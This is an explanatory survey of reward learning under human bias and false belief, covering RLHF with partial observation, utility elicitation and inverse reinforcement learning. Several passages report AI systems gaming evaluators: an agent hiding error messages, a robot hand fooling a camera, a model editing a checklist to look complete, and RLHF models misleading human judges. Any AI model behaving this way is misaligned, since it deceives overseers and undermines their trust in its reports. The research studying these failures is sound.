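### When the true reward can be recovered

If designers know what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, they can attribute her answers to the runs she had in mind instead of the runs that took place. Write B for the table of her beliefs and Γ for the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a total for each run. Lang and colleagues show that her comparisons then determine the true totals, up to a constant, exactly when

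$$B\,\Gamma r=0\;\;\text{implies}\;\;\Gamma r=0\qquad\text{for every reward function } r$$

In words, any change to the rewards that she would never notice must also make no difference to what a run is really worth.

The CUDA example fails this test. When the log shows a success, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent switched off error messages beforehand. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her comparisons determine only the average of their rewards. Rewards of 0 for a success with messages on and 20 for a success with messages off fit her comparisons as well as the true values of 10 and 10, but they give the agent a reason to switch messages off. Knowing her beliefs doesn't resolve this, because her comparisons contain no information about how the two rewards differ.

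In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, which is worth 5 if it works and −1 if it fails, with even odds. By default, the log shows only failures. A verbose setting also reports successes, but each reported success costs 1 because the user doesn't want to read the output. The quiet installation is best, with an average of 2, compared with 1.5 for the verbose one and 0 for stopping after Python. If the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning success, ordinary RLHF picks the verbose setting. If she thinks the chance is 90%, it picks stopping, because she values a silent log at 4.5 on average and stopping carries no risk of a visible failure. A program given her beliefs picks the quiet installation in both cases.

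Lang and colleagues tested four such settings with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that setting did not determine the reward. They also prove that, where the reward is recoverable, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. This helps only if designers can approximate the evaluator's beliefs, but nobody holds explicit probabilities over every possible run of a complicated system.

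To make the task more realistic, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that an evaluator thinks in features, such as whether the software works. Her score for a run is the sum of each feature's value to her multiplied by how strongly she believes it is present. Suppose she values working software at *a* and honest reporting at *b*. One log convinces her that the software works and half convinces her that the report is honest, and she scores it 12, so *a* + 0.5*b* = 12. Another leaves her half convinced of both, and she scores it 7, so 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 7. The designer can solve for *a* = 10 and *b* = 4, then score every run by the features it actually has. If every log left her equally convinced of both features, the designer could work out only *a* + *b*, not the two values separately.

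Lang and Forré call a model of beliefs complete when the feedback determines the true reward in this way. This holds whenever the actual features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features she believed runs had. Designers need to know her features and beliefs to build the exact model, but Lang and Forré prove that a different model can sometimes replace it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, which might contain the concepts people use. The proposal is preliminary, and they ran no experiments on it.

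### Approval and accuracy in language models

Systems trained on approval have produced errors of this kind. Lang and Forré describe a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators watching the video rewarded it for grasping. They also cite a language model that edited a file to make a checklist look complete to a simulated evaluator.

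Wen and colleagues measured the effect on human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. A time limit works much like a partial log, since the judge forms a belief about code she had no time to read. The increases would presumably be smaller for judges with more time or a good set of automatic tests, but people who ask a model for help often have neither.

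### Beliefs about what the system can do

An evaluator who watches a short clip also has to imagine what would happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A perfect driver should take the cliff road. If an evaluator assumes perfect driving and prefers the clip of the cliff road, the car learns to take that road, and if it then drives imperfectly, it goes off the cliff.

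Their model replaces the reward in the clip with a comparison based on her beliefs. Let A(s,a) be how much better it is to take action a in state s than to act as she believes the agent usually would, if the agent then carries on in that usual way. She prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{\text{clip }1}d^{\,t}A(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\text{clip }2}d^{\,t}A(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

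where d is the discount factor and α sets how consistent her answers are. The ideal belief, in their theory, is the one whose preferences lead to the best policy after training. With noise-free answers and a simple agent that obeys all of them, misjudging the value of one action by δ costs at most δ/(1 − d) in expected reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is ten times the error.

A test of the idea used a small grid with cliffs and artificial labels. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels based on its true ability led to an average reward of −7.36, against −8.45 for labels that assumed perfect control. When it moved at random 10% of the time, the labels that assumed perfect control did better (3.11 against 1.47). Labels based on true ability gave the best result at three of the four noise levels.

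Dandekar and colleagues then checked whether real people's beliefs affect their answers. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards caution than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The study supports the claim that beliefs about ability matter, but is weak evidence about how much they matter.

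Developers should show evaluators the agent's current behaviour before asking for their preferences. A video can shift those preferences, so it can also manipulate them. Dandekar and colleagues judge whether a video is manipulative by whether its clips are representative. A developer who shows only the good runs gets more favourable labels but a worse training signal.

### A reward written for the wrong world

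People can also have false beliefs when they write down the reward, before the system does anything. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot with two switches, where the right one leads to a safe end state and the left one to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but believes that the left switch leads to it.

Let the reward be x for pressing the left switch and y for pressing the right one. The reward looks correct to her only if x is greater than y, but the robot ends up safe only if y is greater than x. No reward function meets both conditions, so there is no "true" reward for the robot to recover from what she wrote and maximise. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that this can happen.

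The proof depends on a framework in which rewards belong to actions and the robot can take no action once it reaches an end state. If the supervisor could attach a reward of 1 to the safe state, she would expect the robot to press left, but it would press right and she would get what she wanted. Rewarding outcomes instead of actions therefore avoids this particular problem. However, people who write reward functions often include hints about how to do the task, and the hints will reflect any mistaken beliefs the writers have about the world.

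Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot should work out what the person expected and achieve that. They describe expectations as conditions on how often the robot visits certain states, and their method handles the simplest kind, which are states the robot must reach or avoid. The robot starts by planning with the person's reward in her model of the world. If any of the best plans in that model passes through a state, she can't have wanted the robot to avoid it, or she would have rejected the reward. If she wanted the robot to reach a state, every best plan must pass through it. This leaves one list of states she might want visited and another of states she might want avoided.

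The robot then uses its own, accurate model to look for a plan that respects both lists. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask any questions. In the switch example, the lists contain the safe state and the unsafe state, so the robot presses the right-hand switch. If no possible plan respects both lists, it asks about the states that cause the conflict ("do I need to avoid this?"), updates the lists and tries again. It stops when it finds a plan or establishes that none exists.

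On simulated grids of up to 144 squares, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task, and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. It could not use questions, so the comparison favours the new method. The guarantee that the new method violates no expectations assumes that the robot is given the person's mistaken model and that she plans perfectly using it.

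### Whether mistaken expectations should count

Expectation alignment keeps the outcomes a person expected and discards her idea of how the robot would achieve them. In *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a user asks for tea and suggests that the robot climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can still infer that she may want good leaves and fetch them another way.

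An older approach, explicable planning, tries to match the expected behaviour too. The case for it is that people have to work with these systems. A person who sees a robot do something she didn't expect can't easily tell a clever plan from a fault, so she may stop it when she shouldn't, or learn to ignore surprises and fail to stop it when she should. One way to take account of this is to add a charge for unfamiliar behaviour to the ordinary cost of a plan, so that the planner minimises

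$$\text{cost}(\pi)+\alpha\cdot\text{difference}(\pi,\pi_{\text{expected}})$$

where π is the plan and α sets how much predictability is worth. A robot carrying boxes through a busy warehouse might reasonably take a slightly longer route that everyone can anticipate.

A person's mistaken expectation can also show what they want. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, and assumes that any route will cross the river and pass through the centre, which she would like to see. She doesn't mention this because she thinks it is unavoidable. A planner that corrects her mistake and sends her by metro gets her to the museum, but she misses what she wanted to see on the way.

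With this method, the robot looks for places that every route passes through in the person's picture of the world, and asks her about those its plan would miss. It doesn't need to know her exact picture, only a set of pictures she might have. In a study with 54 people, 68.5% said they would rather buy a robot that asked one well-chosen question than one that asked about everything, which meant 22 questions in the tourist scenario. The study didn't include a robot that asked nothing, so it doesn't show that people want to be asked at all.

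The planner can also explain its choices. Once the tourist hears about the metro, she can say whether she still wants to see the river, and the penalty for surprising her mostly disappears. But explanations take time, and people don't want one for every turn, so a modest α still makes sense for routine decisions. Scoring the planner on whether she approves after hearing the explanation would be a mistake, because the planner would then choose explanations to win her approval, as the agent in the log-file example chose its error messages.

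## Learning a utility function by asking

A planner can ask the tourist whether she wants to see the river. If the detour might make her miss the last entry to the museum, the planner also needs an estimate of how much she values the river compared with the museum. People find it hard to give such numbers, so decision analysts infer them from choices between gambles. This brings back the problem of perceived risk, because people distort the odds in a questionnaire too.

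### The standard gamble

Koenig and Simmons describe the usual procedure, which decision analysts call the standard gamble. A utility function has no natural zero or unit, so the questioner can give the worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The questioner then picks an outcome x in between and offers the client a choice. She can have x for certain, or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The questioner varies p until she doesn't mind which she gets. At that point

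$$u(x)=p\cdot u(\text{best})+(1-p)\cdot u(\text{worst})=p$$

so the probability she names is the utility of x. Repeating this for other outcomes traces out the whole curve.

The last step assumes that she weights outcomes by their stated probabilities. Suppose the worst outcome is nothing, the best is $1,000, and the questioner wants the utility of $570. The 1992 value function gives $570 a utility of 0.61. But the 1992 weighting function gives an 80% chance a weight of only about 0.61, so she keeps choosing the $570 until the chance of winning $1,000 reaches about 80%, and the questioner records a utility of 0.80 instead of 0.61. For outcomes she values little, the recorded utility is too low because she overweights small chances. An outcome worth 0.10 to her is recorded as about 0.03.

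A planner that uses the recorded 0.80 will correctly predict the client's choice between $570 for certain and a gamble on $1,000 or nothing, because she was asked about that choice. It goes wrong when both options are risky. Between a 50% chance of $570 and a 35% chance of $1,000, the planner picks the first, which it scores at 0.40 against 0.35. The client would pick the second, which has a CPT value of 0.34 against 0.26 for the first. A planner that used her actual utility of 0.61 for the $570 and unweighted probabilities would also pick the second (0.35 against 0.31), so the recorded utility gives the wrong choice whether the planner is meant to predict her choices or serve her values.

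### Questions in which the probabilities cancel

One fix is to ask the client questions whose answers don't depend on how she weighs probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* proposes the trade-off method, in which she always compares one gamble with another.

In their experiment on money, people imagined investing abroad just before a two-candidate election. A common investment would pay 80,000 marks if candidate 1 won and 100,000 if candidate 2 won. A new investment would pay only 10,000 if candidate 1 won, and people said how much it would have to pay if candidate 2 won for them to value both investments equally. The 13 finance researchers in the analysis answered 215,000 on average. Each person's answer then replaced the 100,000 in the common investment, and they answered the question again. The next three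 average answers were 345,000, 503,000 and 709,000.

Let a be the weight a person gives to a win by candidate 2, and b the weight she gives to a win by candidate 1. For someone who gave the average answers, in thousands of marks, the first two mean that

$$a\,[u(215)-u(100)]=b\,[u(80)-u(10)]$$
$$a\,[u(345)-u(215)]=b\,[u(80)-u(10)]$$

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and *a* cancels. The step from 100 to 215 is therefore worth as much as the step from 215 to 345, and as much as each later step. If the first amount has a utility of 0 and the last has a utility of 1, the three in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The last 206,000 marks are worth the same to this person as the first 115,000, which is ordinary diminishing utility.

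Nobody told the participants how likely either candidate was to win. The method needs only that a person gives the event the same weight each time, whether that weight is accurate, distorted or a guess. Wakker and Deneffe expect the method to work better for most people when the probabilities are stated, but they left the probabilities out to make the test harder.

The method needs a few more questions than the standard gamble, and its options are more complicated. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so a careless first answer shifts all the later ones. In a second experiment, about years of life after an operation, Wakker and Deneffe could use the answers of only 41 of 54 people. Five of those they dropped gave answers that implied preferring less to more, and four ran out of plausible years before the last question. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion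 Under Prospect Theory*, add that the method measures utility for gains and losses separately. It therefore can't be used by itself to compare a loss with a gain.

### Correcting the answers with prospect theory

The other repair keeps the standard gamble and corrects the result. Decision analysts traditionally assume expected utility both when they calculate the best decision and when they interpret the client's answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, assume it only for the calculation. In the example, the questioner uses the weighting function to convert the client's 0.80 to 0.61, then gives that figure to a planner that maximises expected utility with undistorted probabilities.

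This approach uses prospect theory to interpret the client's answers and expected utility to make the decision, so it combines two positions that can look like rivals. It is close to the textbook view that a planner should predict distortions without adopting them. Here, the behaviour to predict is how the client answers the questionnaire. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the correction when nobody can go back to the client and resolve the biases with her. In their experiment, it removed the discrepancies between the standard gamble and the certainty-equivalent method, which fixes the gamble and varies the sure amount. This is encouraging, although both methods could still agree on a wrong value.

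The proposal presupposes that probability weighting and loss aversion are mistakes, or at least that a planner shouldn't act on them. Someone who accepts Buchak's defence of the Allais choices would say that the correction throws away part of what the client cares about. It also presupposes that prospect theory describes the client accurately, including her reference point. The calculation above assumed that she counts every result as a gain over nothing. If she thinks of the sure outcome as already hers, the gamble offers her a gain with probability p and a loss with probability 1 − p. If loss aversion multiplies any drop in utility by λ, her indifference implies

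$$u(x)=\frac{w^{+}(p)}{w^{+}(p)+\lambda\,w^{-}(1-p)}$$

With the 1992 medians, an answer of 0.80 now means a utility of 0.51 instead of 0.61.

Wakker and Deneffe's data allow a rough check because some participants also answered standard-gamble questions about the amounts the trade-off method had produced. The table compares their average answers with the answers each theory predicts for outcomes with those utilities, using the 1992 medians.

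| Utility by the trade-off method | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by expected utility | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Predicted by probability weighting alone | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Predicted by weighting and loss aversion | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Average answer, years of life (20 people) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Average answer, money (35 people) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

People's answers were too high for every outcome, even the lowest, where probability weighting alone predicts an answer that is too low. Loss aversion would explain the high answers. For years of life, the full theory comes closest overall. For money, uncorrected expected utility comes closest, and the full correction would turn the average answer of 0.79 into a utility of 0.50, whereas the trade-off method gives 0.75. These are averages over small groups who made hypothetical choices, but they suggest that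 correcting with standard parameters can add more error than it removes. A designer would want to estimate the parameters for each client, which takes more questions.

Some economists doubt that CPT is the right model to use here. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, conclude that it would have to explain their data much better to be taken seriously. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, find that expected utility works well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40% of people, and they strongly reject prospect theory's account of probability weighting. If they are right, the problem with the standard gamble is that one of its options is certain. *Equal Tails* proposes to avoid this by giving all the options being compared the same range of outcomes, so that none is certain.

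### Asking only what could change the plan

Estimating a person's utility curve for money takes only a handful of questions. A planning problem with 90 states and 10 actions has 900 rewards, which is too many to ask a person about with a standard gamble for each. But a planner can often find the best plan while most of the rewards are known only roughly.

Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, have the planner keep a lower and an upper bound on each reward. Let R be the set of all reward functions within the bounds, and V_r(π) the expected reward of policy π if the true rewards are r. The maximum regret of a policy is the most that the client could lose by following it instead of the best policy for her true rewards:

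$$\text{MR}(\pi)=\max_{r\in R}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_r(\pi')-V_r(\pi)\Big]$$

The planner picks the policy with the lowest maximum regret. If that figure is acceptably small, it can stop asking.

Suppose a tour has time for one stop, and the planner starts with these bounds on what each stop is worth to the tourist.

| Stop | Lower bound | Upper bound | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 4 | 10 | 3 |
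| Park | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Café | −5 | 3 | 15 |

The museum's maximum regret is 3 because it might be worth 4 when the park is worth 7. That is the lowest of the three, so the planner provisionally chooses the museum. A planner that maximised the guaranteed reward would choose the park, which is worth at least 5, and might miss a museum worth 10.

The planner now asks whether the museum is worth at least 7, the midpoint of its range. If she says yes, the museum is at least as good as the park could possibly be, and the planner has found the best plan with one question. The museum's exact value, which could be anywhere from 7 to 10, doesn't affect the choice. If she says no, the planner switches to the park, which can now be at most 2 points worse than the museum. It never asks about the café, because even at its best the café is worse than the museum at its worst. A planner that simply tried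 to reduce its uncertainty would have started with the café, which has the widest range of the three.

In longer problems, a plan may visit some states often and others rarely. Regan and Boutilier therefore multiply the width of each reward's range by how often the plan uses that reward. They do the same for the rival plan that would cause the most regret, then ask about the reward with the largest product.

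They tested this on 20 random problems with 50 rewards each. On average, the planner needed fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions to find a provably optimal policy and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. A planner that always asked about the reward with the widest range cut the uncertainty to 16%, but its regret fell more slowly. On a problem about dividing computing resources between servers, with 900 rewards, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and the planner had asked about only 12% of the rewards.

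The simulated users in these tests never gave a wrong answer, and the guarantee depends on that. Regan and Boutilier note that a designer can rephrase "is this worth at least b?" as a standard gamble, so that people don't have to judge rewards directly. But their answers would then reflect the bias. A client for whom an outcome is worth 0.61 prefers it to a 70% chance of the best outcome, so the planner sets the lower bound at 0.70 and permanently rules out the true value. Questions in the trade-off form would avoid this. People may also call a state good because of what it leads to, whereas a reward should cover only the state itself. The planner would then count the later benefit twice.

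### When an answer is worth its cost

Regan and Boutilier's planner asks all its questions before it acts, but a tour guide meets each visitor once and can't begin with an interview. *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, by Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, describes a guide who suggests climbing a hill for the view, sees that the tourist looks tired, and offers a café instead. Their planner treats questions as actions it can take during the tour, each with a penalty for annoying the user. Facts about the user, such as whether she likes the outdoors, start out unknown, and the plan branches on the answers.

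In one of their examples, a pub has a utility of 40 for someone who likes social places and 20 for someone who doesn't. Suppose the alternative is a park with a utility of 30 for everyone, and the two kinds of visitor are equally common. Without asking, the planner gets an average of 30 from either place. If it asks first, it can take the sociable visitors to the pub and the others to the park, for an average of 35. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it lowers utility by less than 5. If the park had a utility of 45, the planner would choose it whatever the visitor answered, so asking would have no benefit.

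Lindsay and colleagues compared their planner with one that never asked and planned for the average user. Their planner reduced costs by 7% to 8% in three kinds of problem where it could ask only at suitable moments, such as asking about museums while standing in one, and by 7% to 10% when it could ask at any time. All the preferences were synthetic. In the tour problems, the gains were largest for users who liked few things, since a plan made for the average user suited them worst. The planner could not adapt its plans in very small problems, and it failed to find good plans in very large ones.

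These planners need a list of relevant facts in advance. A 2026 method called REVOIR lets a language model propose the possibilities. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, designed it for assistants that receive ambiguous requests. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answer under different guesses, and estimates how much better its next action would be once it had that answer. If G(a) is the benefit of action a and the assistant gets only one try, it asks when

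$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(a)\mid\text{answer}\big]\Big]-\text{cost of asking}\;>\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(a)\big]$$

This generalises the pub calculation. If the user can correct the assistant afterwards, acting also produces information, so the right-hand side increases and asking first becomes less attractive.

One test used household cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked.

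On ambiguous factual questions, a version that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty was almost as accurate but needed to ask more questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on the corrections and needed fewer clarifications in total, while the other methods in that comparison needed more. Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think didn't have this effect. Above a low level of effort, it asked very few questions and seemed to spend the time polishing its answer.

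Language models simulated the users in both tests. In the factual test, human annotators agreed in 72 of 89 cases with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

The rule relies on the planner maximising an expectation. A free answer never leaves such a planner worse off on average, because the planner can ignore it. But a planner that weights probabilities, like Buchak's agent, might turn down free information about what its client wants.

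### Learning from comparisons

The comparisons used in RLHF are a simpler kind of question, because the person only has to say which of two options she prefers. The usual model of the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisily rational model applied to two options. If V(A) and V(B) are the values of two options to her, she prefers A with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[V(A)-V(B)]\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[V(A)-V(B)]}}$$

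where β sets how consistent she is. With β at 1, she picks an option that is 1 point better 73% of the time, and one that is 2 points better 88% of the time. A learning program works backwards and looks for the values that make her actual answers most probable. Her inconsistency is useful here, because an option that she picks 73% of the time must be about 1 point better. If she always picked the better option, her answers would reveal only the order.

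The formula doesn't specify how V depends on risk. If a robot's action has several possible outcomes, the program needs an assumption about how she combines them, usually that she averages. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when she doesn't average.

A user is considering a route with a 1% chance of a collision. With the weighting function and loss parameters that Tung and colleagues use, the 1% counts as about 5.7%, and loss aversion multiplies this by 2.25. Ignoring the curvature of the value function, she avoids the route as if a collision were 13 times as bad as she really considers it. A program that assumes she weights outcomes by their actual probabilities can fit her choices only by learning that inflated penalty. For a route with an even chance of a collision, the right multiple would be about 2, so the penalty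 learned from rare risks would be far too high.

Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, they ran the simulation 50 times and treated the results as the distribution of outcomes. They described each result by five features: how close the robot came to a pedestrian, how far it made pedestrians deviate, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features.

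Three kinds of synthetic user then compared pairs of actions. The first averaged the rewards, the second followed CPT with the 1992 median parameters, and the third followed a stronger version of CPT, with λ at 3 and more distorted probabilities. One learning program modelled users as averaging rewards, while the other modelled them with CPT and estimated its parameters together with the reward weights. Tung and colleagues tested both programs on new scenes and measured regret, the value lost by taking the action the program ranked highest instead of the one the user would have chosen.

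On average over five repetitions, each program did better with the users it was designed for. When users averaged, the averaging program had lower regret because the CPT program had to estimate extra parameters that didn't help. When users followed either version of CPT, the CPT program had substantially lower regret, which kept falling with more comparisons.

This supports the claim that the wrong model of risk leads to worse choices, but the comparison is narrower than its labels suggest. The averaging program used a linear utility function, so it couldn't represent ordinary risk aversion, and a curved one might have brought its results closer to the CPT program's. The regret measure also compares actions rather than reward weights, so the CPT program could choose well with the wrong weights if errors in its risk parameters cancelled them out. That would be harmless for a planner that imitates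 the user's perception, but not for one that follows Bleichrodt and colleagues by keeping only the weights and maximising expected utility with them.

The method can miss rare events. A collision with a true probability of 1% has a 61% chance of never appearing in 50 simulated runs, and the smallest nonzero risk estimate that 50 runs can give is 2%. The comparisons are therefore most likely to leave out the rarest dangers, on which the two models differ most.

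Tung and colleagues leave a test with people to future work. Such a test would show whether real users follow CPT closely enough for its extra parameters to be worth fitting when each person answers perhaps a few dozen questions. It would also need a way to show people a distribution. The synthetic users evaluated all 50 results at once, using their exact frequencies. A person would have to read percentages or watch clips, and if the clips happened to show no collision, the program could mistake her false belief about the robot for a preference for risk. A useful study would ask people what they thought the chances were as well as which action they preferred, and would include a learning program with a cautious utility function and undistorted probabilities.

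## Inferring a utility function from behaviour

A planner often has to learn about people it cannot question, such as a driver approaching a junction. A client who has managed her own savings for years can be questioned, but she has already made far more choices than she would agree to make for a decision analyst. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such behaviour by looking for reward functions that would explain it. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a reward function and works out what to do.

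### From actions to rewards

Every IRL method needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how people turn a reward into actions. The earliest methods assumed that people act optimally, and many later ones use the noisily rational model, which allows for random mistakes. The program then takes candidate reward functions R and calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each. By Bayes' rule,

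$$P(R\mid\text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid R)\,P(R)$$

The first factor on the right comes from the behaviour model. The second is the prior, which is how plausible R was before the program had any data on behaviour.

If the behaviour model is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too. Suppose a commuter can take a main road, which always takes 28 minutes, or a back road with a level crossing. The back road takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 70 minutes on the tenth, when the crossing stays shut. It averages 25 minutes, but she takes the main road. A program that assumes she maximises average reward has to infer that she dislikes each wait at the crossing at least as much as 30 minutes of extra travel, on top of the time the wait takes.

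There are other explanations in which she doesn't mind the crossing itself. Very long journeys may be disproportionately bad for her. If she therefore minimises the average square of her journey time, the main road scores 784 and the back road 850. Or she may overweight small probabilities. If she does so as the 1992 median for losses predicts, the 10% chance counts as 17% and the back road feels like 28.5 minutes.

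The mistake matters when the situation changes. Suppose roadworks close the main road, leaving a 40-minute route on which she is sure to stop at the crossing and a 65-minute detour with no stop. The program adds its 30-minute penalty to the first route and sends her on the detour, which wastes 25 minutes. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because if she took the main road every day for a year, the noisily rational model would attribute her consistency to an even larger penalty.

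### Separating what a person wants from how she plans

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's reward function cannot be inferred from her behaviour alone. They represent a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and the planner p, which includes all her biases, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knew exactly what she would do in every situation would know the policy p(R), but not p or R.

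For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The table gives five pairs of planner and reward function that fit the commuter's choice equally well.

| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
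| Minimises average cost | Short journeys and no stops at the crossing |
| Overweights small probabilities | Short journeys |
| Takes the main road whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for taking the main road, 0 otherwise |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for taking the main road, 0 otherwise |

IRL has two milder ambiguities. The first is the scale of the rewards, which is harmless because doubling every reward changes no choices. The second is that several reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour in one environment, which an observer can resolve by watching the person in others. Watching the commuter in more environments would not rule out the last three rows, because an observer can extend each of them to fit whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever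 policy an assistant follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the assistant's regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the last three rows, even though they look absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest description of the commuter's whole policy has 1,000 lines. No pair can be much shorter, because adding one line that applies the planner to the reward turns the pair into a description of the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only the policy and a few more lines, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be.

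Preferring simpler explanations also cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R fit a person's behaviour, so does the explanation that she wants the opposite of R and plans so badly that she always gets the opposite of what she wants. This second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs.

A sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it also has to specify how large a mistake each action was. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full description would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present the claim that the sensible pair is longer as a conjecture, but if it were false, the sensible and absurd pairs would still tie on simplicity.

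The result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true planner-reward pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't make the inference work, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward alone.

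### Adding assumptions or other evidence

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as rational and which wants are likely. A designer can build some of them into a system. For example, assuming that people usually try to get what they want rules out the commuter who ignores her rewards and the one who picks whatever she likes least. It does not rule out a commuter who only wants to take the main road, because she gets what she wants. Ruling her out requires an assumption about wants, such as that people care about results like short journeys and not about the actions themselves.

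Neither assumption settles whether the commuter dislikes the crossing, overweights small probabilities or genuinely dislikes very long journeys. All three explanations describe a fairly sensible commuter. Choosing among them requires a view on whether her caution is a preference or a mistake, which IRL cannot supply. Asking her is useful, but the theorem still applies because her answers are also behaviour, and the designer needs a model of how she produces them.

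One compromise is to learn the planner, starting from the assumption that people are close to noisily rational. Rohin Shah and colleagues did this in 2019 with a neural network. According to Lazzati and Metelli, this approach can represent almost any bias but needs many demonstrations, sometimes from several environments. The method had very limited benefits in Shah and colleagues' own tests, which they attributed to the network planning less reliably than an exact calculation.

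Evidence about a decision-maker's internal reasoning could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may do so because she wants the money and estimates from her cards that she will probably win, or because she wants Bob to win, hoping to seduce him, and estimates from his confidence that he probably will. Anyone who could read her algorithm could tell which. This might be practical for a computer program, provided that variables with names like "chance of winning" represent what their names suggest. For a human brain, somebody would first have to work out which activity represents what.

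A planner that influences people faces a further difficulty because its actions change the evidence about what they want. Suppose the best plan for a client's real wants is worth 10, and an advertising campaign could make her pursue something that is easy to provide and would be worth 100 if she truly wanted it. If the planner gives a 20% probability to the theory that she wants whatever she pursues, the campaign has an expected value of 20, so the planner chooses it even if it is worthless by her original wants. Armstrong and Mindermann propose detecting such cases by measuring how badly the person's new behaviour serves her earlier reward function, but that again requires knowing the reward function.

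### When biases carry information

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the program knows the person's biases. They simulated people by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Short-sighted simulated people planned only a few steps ahead, optimists inflated the chances of good outcomes, and noisily rational people sometimes chose a worse action. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they could not have checked the inferred one against it.

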